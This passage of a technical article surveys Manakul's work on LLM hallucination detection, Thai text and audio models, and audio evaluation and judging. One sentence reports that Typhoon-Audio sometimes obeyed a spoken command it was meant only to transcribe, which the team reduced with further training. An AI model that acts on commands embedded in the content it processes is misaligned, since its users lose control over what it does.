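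The other detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, so access to probabilities or internal states doesn't solve the problem. A second model helped more. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a classifier on its internal states, and combined the two scores:

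Combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score

They chose the weight λ on separate validation data. When Qwen2.5-7B answered the science questions, using only its own internal states to detect self-consistent errors gave an AUROC of 0.825. Using only Llama 3.1-70B's gave 0.874, and combining the two gave 0.879. Almost all the benefit came from the second model, so in principle an open model could check a closed model's answers. Unlike SelfCheckGPT, the classifier needs labelled examples.

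### True statements that vary, and the cost of checking

SelfCheckGPT can also make the opposite mistake and flag a true statement because other samples word it differently or leave it out. Comparing meanings instead of words prevents some of these errors, which probably explains part of the NLI and prompting variants' lead over the single-word variant. Omissions are harder to handle. The NLI formula drops the "no bearing" option, so even a sample that doesn't mention Wimbledon contributes a value.

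A sentence can also mix true and false claims. In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) split answers into three-part facts, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure), and checked each fact against the samples. One version counted how many samples contained the exact fact. Another had an LLM judge whether each sample's text supported it. To compare the method with SelfCheckGPT, they gave each sentence the score of its least supported fact.

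FactSelfCheck also reran SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant on the GPT-3 biographies, with Llama-3.1-70B as the checker. The variant scored 93.6, against 93.4 in the original, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. FactSelfCheck's own method scored 92.5 with the LLM judging the text and 88.5 with exact matching, as one would expect if true facts often appear in different words.

But the order changed on a second dataset, built from more varied questions:

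| Method | Biographies | Varied questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 21.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.5 | 32.6 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 93.6 | 46.9 |
| FactSelfCheck, LLM judging the text | 92.5 | 42.8 |
| FactSelfCheck, exact matching | 88.5 | 48.5 |

The scores in the last column are lower partly because only about a fifth of those sentences were false. The NLI variant still did much worse there than the prompting variant, even though the two scored almost the same on biographies. One set of GPT-3 biographies was therefore too narrow a basis for choosing between them. Manakul and colleagues had named the focus on biographies and the scoring of whole sentences as limitations.

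FactSelfCheck scored 93.4 at finding individual false facts in the biographies, compared with 86.2 for SelfCheckGPT, which was not designed for that task. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied the labels for this test. Sawczyn and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to correct the biographies. Without hints, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. This rose to 25% when GPT-4o was given a list of suspect sentences from SelfCheckGPT, and to 31% with a list of suspect facts from FactSelfCheck. Most of the text was still wrong even with the more precise warnings, because GPT-4o had to make the corrections from memory.

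Comparing 1,908 sentences with 20 samples each takes 38,160 yes-or-no questions. Manakul and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $20 with GPT-3.5-turbo and $200 with GPT-3 at 2023 prices, not counting the cost of generating the samples. The NLI variant avoids these charges because its model can run on the user's own computer. FactSelfCheck is more expensive. Sawczyn and colleagues extracted 5,488 facts from the same biographies, and checking each one against 20 samples takes about 110,000 questions. Tan and colleagues' method is much cheaper to run because its second model only has to read the answer once.

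### Later work on reliability

By then, Manakul had already worked on comparing different models' outputs. *CrossCheckGPT*, which Hugging Face dates to 22 May 2024, ranks models by how much they hallucinate, checking each model's output against that of others. The models it ranks handle images or sound as well as text. Agreement between models is better evidence that a claim is true than agreement among one model's answers, provided the models don't make the same mistakes.

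*SkillAggregation*, the 2025 method for weighting several LLM judges, also deals with false statements. Besides the Chatbot Arena comparisons, its test sets were HaluEval-Dialogue, which covers hallucinations in conversation, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

MQAG discarded questions that left a model guessing among the options. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025), a paper by Sun, Manakul and colleagues on making a model forget a person, such guessing is evidence that the knowledge is gone and not just masked.

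## Thai-language and audio models at SCB 10X and Stanford

SelfCheckGPT and MQAG check text that existing models produce, but at SCB 10X Manakul helped build models, first for Thai text and then for speech. The company, the technology investment arm of the financial group SCBX, publishes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its Typhoon models, so anyone can download, run and adapt them.

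### Adapting an English-centred model to Thai

More than 70 million people speak Thai, but Thai makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies much of the training text for LLMs. In *Typhoon*, Pipatanakul, Jirabovonvisut and colleagues (2023) found that much of this Thai text is duplicated or written to attract search engines. They started with about 3 terabytes of Thai text to build the first Typhoon model. *Typhoon 2* (Pipatanakul, Manakul and colleagues, 2024) reports that this was roughly 200 billion tokens, of which 44 billion remained after duplicates and junk were removed, and 5 billion after a further selection of good websites by hand. The shortage has since eased, and in August 2026 Ai2's *How researchers adapted Dolma for better Thai language models* described a cleaned Thai corpus of 47 billion tokens.

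Thai also costs more to process. A tokenizer built mainly on English text has single tokens for many English words but few for Thai ones, so it breaks Thai into characters or even parts of characters. The tokenizer of Mistral-7B, the model that the Typhoon team started from, did barely better on Thai than splitting it into single characters. More tokens make a model slower to write, and less text fits within its input limit. The team added 5,000 Thai tokens and measured the gain against GPT-4's tokenizer:

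Efficiency = GPT-4's token count / the model's token count

A Thai text that is 1,000 tokens long for GPT-4 is about 1,075 for Mistral and about 382 for Typhoon, which makes Typhoon 2.62 times as token-efficient as GPT-4. SCBX's launch statement, *SCB 10X unveils a high-performance large language model “Typhoon” optimized for Thai*, presented this as "2.62 times faster" than GPT-3.5, but the paper measured token counts, not speed.

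Five billion tokens is far too little to train a capable LLM from scratch, so the team used continual pretraining, which means training a finished model further on new text. They started with Mistral-7B, which had predicted Thai better than three alternatives, including one with 34 billion parameters, in early trials. Half of the new training text was English, to keep the model from forgetting what it already knew. The team trained it with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves most of the original ones unchanged.

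To test the result, the team collected 646 multiple-choice questions from five Thai exams and called the set ThaiExam. The scores, in percent, were these:

| Exam | Questions | Typhoon-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONET (final-year school subjects) | 170 | 37.9 | 41.6 | 53.1 |
| IC (licence for investment consultants) | 95 | 39.3 | 44.4 | 65.8 |
| TGAT (reasoning and English) | 90 | 70.0 | 68.9 | 76.7 |
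| TPAT-1 (aptitude for medical school) | 116 | 41.4 | 39.7 | 49.1 |
| A-Level (applied school knowledge) | 175 | 32.4 | 35.5 | 56.4 |
| Average | | 44.2 | 46.0 | 60.2 |

With four or five options per question, guessing would score 20% to 25%. Typhoon-7B was close to GPT-3.5 in December 2023 and well ahead of the next open model, SeaLLM-7B, which scored 36.6. It beat GPT-3.5 on TGAT by a single question. The comparison leaves out Mistral-7B itself, so it can't show how much of Typhoon-7B's score came from the Thai training.

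Manakul is third of the paper's seven authors.

### Typhoon 2 and the audio models

A year later, Manakul was second of twelve authors on *Typhoon 2*, which introduced text models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and models for images, speech and safety filtering. The team built them on newer open models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The team gave up the special Thai tokenizer and its efficiency because these newer models could already process some Thai and other researchers had found that adding tokens could make a model worse.

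Further Thai training still helped, though less than the choice of starting model. It raised Llama 3.1 8B from 45.8 to 51.2 on ThaiExam, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.7 before any Thai training and 58.9 after it. Pipatanakul and colleagues warned that these scores had risen far above those of a typical Thai person. They attributed this to overfitting and contamination (exam questions appearing in training data), but kept using ThaiExam as a signal during development.

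Manakul led the work on audio. Manakul and colleagues first posted *Enhancing Low-Resource Language and Instruction Following Capabilities of Audio Language Models* in September 2024. An audio language model of this kind has three parts. An encoder turns sound into numbers, an adapter converts those numbers into a form that an LLM can read, and the LLM writes the answer. Since the encoders and LLMs in existing open models had seen many languages, one might expect the combined models to cope with Thai. They mostly failed:

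| Model | English words wrong | Thai words wrong | Thai questions about a recording (0–100) | Thai spoken instructions (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 6.9% | 95.1% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| SALMONN | 5.8% | 98.1% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| DiVA | 30.3% | 65.2% | 15.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 6.0% | 13.6% | 62.1 | 3.9 |
| Typhoon-Audio | 8.7% | 14.2% | 64.6 | 6.1 |
| Typhoon2-Audio | 5.8% | 14.0% | 70.0 | 6.8 |

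Typhoon-Audio has the same design as SALMONN, with a Typhoon LLM and a speech encoder tuned on Thai. The team first trained only the adapter, on 1.82 million examples of transcription and sound description. They then trained the adapter and weights added to the LLM on 640,000 examples of mixed tasks.

The mix of examples mattered a great deal. When the second stage used 600,000 English examples, the share of Thai words the model got wrong rose from 13.5% to 80.9%. With a third as many examples, and about a tenth of the prompts and answers in Thai, the share was 16.8%. The model also could not translate Thai speech into English until the team added about 20,000 translation examples.

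As a side effect of training on spoken commands, the model sometimes obeyed a command it was supposed to transcribe. The team also trained it to transcribe some of the same recordings, which cut the error rate from 19.1% to 16.9%.

Typhoon-Audio was comparable to Gemini-1.5-Pro in Thai, but in English it scored 48.8 on questions about a recording, against Gemini's 74.1. The paper's abstract nonetheless calls the two models comparable in both languages. Typhoon2-Audio narrowed the English gap to about five points by replacing the LLM while keeping the same audio training recipe, but it became worse at telling male from female voices. Both versions handled background noise poorly, probably because most of their training recordings were clean.

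All of these models are now old. A later version, Typhoon 2.1, has 12 billion parameters and is built on Google's Gemma 3. It beat the 70-billion-parameter Typhoon 2 on a Thai conversation test at less than a quarter of the running cost, according to Google DeepMind's *SCBX Group utilizes Gemma 3 12B*. Competition has also grown. Attapol T. (2025), in *JAI-1*, reported a 75-billion-parameter Thai model that outperformed the same version of Typhoon 2. In April 2026, Thailand's national science agency launched ThaiLLM, a model meant as public infrastructure. Its first four variants include a Typhoon version from SCB 10X, according to The Nation Thailand's *ThaiLLM launched to strengthen Thailand's national AI capacity* (2026). The newest release, *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), is a pair of small models that read Thai documents and came out in November.

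### What people want from a voice model

Typhoon-Audio's scores come from fixed tests, and a good score on those doesn't necessarily mean that people like using the model. Li, Held and colleagues (2025) checked this directly in *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*. Manakul was fifth of seven authors, and the team did the work at Stanford.

They recruited 484 people in the United States who had used chatbots before. Each participant asked a question aloud, read answers from two unnamed systems and chose the better one. The team compared six systems and collected 500 votes on each of the 15 possible pairs, for 7,500 in total. Five of the systems were audio language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini and Typhoon. The sixth was a pipeline in which OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper transcribed the question and a text-only Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters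 answered it.

The pipeline won, even though GPT-4o had the best results on the fixed tests. A transcript loses tone of voice, but few of the questions depended on tone. The researchers listened to a sample of 100 questions, and half were requests for knowledge, such as "What is galaxy?" Participants who explained their votes mostly mentioned how detailed or helpful the written answer was.

The team then compared the users' ranking with each of 20 benchmarks. The highest correlation was 0.33 by Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With 15 pairs and no ties, 0.33 means that the rankings agree on ten pairs and disagree on five. The highest Spearman rank correlation was 0.49, whereas popular benchmarks for text models exceed 0.8.

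Together, the benchmarks explained only 30% of the variation in users' preferences. The strongest positive predictor was a test of guessing the speaker's age. Every model did worse than chance on that test, so it can hardly have measured a skill that users valued.

Six systems are a small sample for estimating a correlation, and the setting favoured some of them. Participants were paid for single questions, not long conversations, and they read the answers instead of hearing them. Typhoon sometimes replied in Thai, which American users marked down. I think the result is good evidence that the benchmarks of early 2025 did not measure what users cared about, but weak evidence about which model was best.

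### AudioJudge: using a model to rate speech

Collecting thousands of votes for every new model is expensive. Manakul's Cambridge work had shown that an LLM can stand in for human raters by comparing texts in pairs. In *AudioJudge* (2025), Manakul, Woody Haosheng Gan and colleagues tried the same approach with audio. Manakul and Gan contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at the EACL conference in March 2026.

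The judge is an ordinary audio language model, prompted with two clips and a question about them. On single pairs of clips, GPT-4o's audio version did poorly at first. It improved when the researchers joined the clips into one recording and put four solved examples in front. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows, with 50 as the level of guessing:

| Question | Basic prompt | Joined clips and examples | People |
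|---|---|---|---|
| Do the two pronunciations match? | 46.0 | 66.5 | 69.5 |
| Which clip is spoken faster? | 46.9 | 55.3 | 77.8 |
| Is it the same speaker? | 61.5 | 70.0 | 83.0 |
| Which English clip sounds more natural? | 70.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| Which Thai clip is pronounced better? | 65.5 | 64.0 | 77.5 |

Models trained specifically to rate speech quality did better on English, where the best scored 85.0, but none scored above 62.5 on Thai. For a language with little speech that has been rated for quality, prompting a general model may be better.

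The researchers also used the judge to rank whole systems. They wrote 82 spoken instructions that call for a particular delivery, such as an accent or a whisper, and collected 508 human judgments of the spoken replies from 13 systems. They then split the judging among three prompts. One considered only the words, another only tone and expression, and the third only clarity and fluency. The three verdicts went to a majority vote. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, this raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 0.846 to 0.912. Spearman's formula uses d, the number of places by which each system's two ranks differ, and n, the number of systems:

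ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

For 13 systems, a Spearman correlation of 0.912 corresponds to squared rank differences that sum to 32. This would happen, for example, if eight systems were each placed two ranks too high or too low and the other five were placed exactly right.

A judge that is often wrong about single clips can still rank systems this well because a ranking averages over many clips. Suppose system A gives the better reply to all 82 instructions, and the judge picks the better reply only 65% of the time. It should choose A about 53 times, and if its mistakes are independent, the chance that A wins more than half the comparisons is above 99%. Real systems are more evenly matched, so the ranking is less certain, but random errors still tend to cancel out. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that the judge is reliable on a single recording.

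When people had rated two spoken answers as equal, every model tested tended to choose the longer one. Manakul and colleagues argue that this did little harm to the ranking, since ties made up only about a fifth of the data and no one system benefited. But a system tuned to give long answers could benefit, because errors that always favour the same system do not cancel out.

The judges also showed positional bias. On the speaking-rate task, GPT-4o heard each pair in both orders and, for 49.2% of pairs, called whichever clip came second faster. When it judged the content of spoken answers, order didn't affect about 90% of its verdicts. The bias grew as the clips became harder to tell apart.

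### SODA: audio and text as one stream

Typhoon-Audio added audio understanding to a text model that had already been trained. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) instead introduces SODA, a family of models trained on audio and text together from the start. Manakul and William Held conceived and led the project. Manakul also did most of the work, including the data processing, training and experiments, and wrote the paper. Its acknowledgements describe a joint position at Stanford that SCB 10X supports.

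SODA uses an existing program called Mimi, which cuts sound into 12.5 frames per second and describes each frame with eight tokens. The first token mostly captures what is said, and the other seven capture how it sounds. Manakul and colleagues put these tokens in a single sequence with the transcript, alternating between the two after each utterance. The model learns to predict the next token, as a text LLM does, so it can transcribe speech by continuing audio with text or produce speech by continuing text with audio.

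The acoustic tokens let the model keep a speaker's voice, but they have a cost. The researchers compared three versions with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 30 billion tokens:

| Tokens used | Spoken grammar (sBLIMP) | Spoken vocabulary (sWUGGY) | Acoustic consistency (Salmon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 58.6 | 72.1 | 67.3 |
| Semantic and acoustic | 50.9 | 59.0 | 70.1 |
| Semantic, acoustic and text | 50.4 | 58.1 | 70.4 |

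sBLIMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing scores 50. Adding acoustic tokens therefore removed nearly all of the model's measurable ability to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical speech. The set-up may explain part of the loss, because with eight tokens per frame instead of one, 30 billion tokens cover only an eighth as much speech. The team accepted the loss because adding text changed these scores little and made transcription and speech synthesis possible.

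They next asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more data. They trained 64 models at seven levels of compute and found the best model size N and number of training tokens D at each level. Both grow as powers of the compute C:

N ∝ C^0.367 and D ∝ C^0.579

Ten times the compute therefore requires about 3.8 times the data (10^0.579) and 2.3 times the model size (10^0.367). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two factors should multiply to ten. They multiply to 8.8 because the researchers fitted the two curves separately, so the exponents are approximate. Chinchilla, a 2022 study of text models, found that data and model size should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Manakul and colleagues suggest that audio needs more data because each audio token carries less information than a text token. A second of speech takes 100 audio tokens but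 only about four text tokens.

The final models have 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and all of them trained on 500 billion tokens. That is more data than the formula recommends, especially for the small ones, but a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run than a larger one. The largest got 5.0% of words wrong when transcribing English, compared with 28.1% for the smallest. Acoustic consistency stayed at about 70 at every size, and sBLIMP rose only to 52.4. In one sample on the project page, the largest model continued the spoken words "The capital of England is" by calling London "the third largest city in the vertical index".

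Most earlier projects started from a text LLM. At 1.7 billion parameters, a model built this way had more general knowledge than one trained from scratch, but it got 17.3% of words wrong in transcription, compared with 7.0% for the other.

SODA can't yet pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, so most other uses require fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned it for translation that preserves the speaker's voice. On Spanish to English, SODA scored 13.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 3.5 for the same network without pretraining. An early trial version reached 20.9 despite its weaker English, because it had trained on eight languages, including Thai, while the final models were trained only on English speech.
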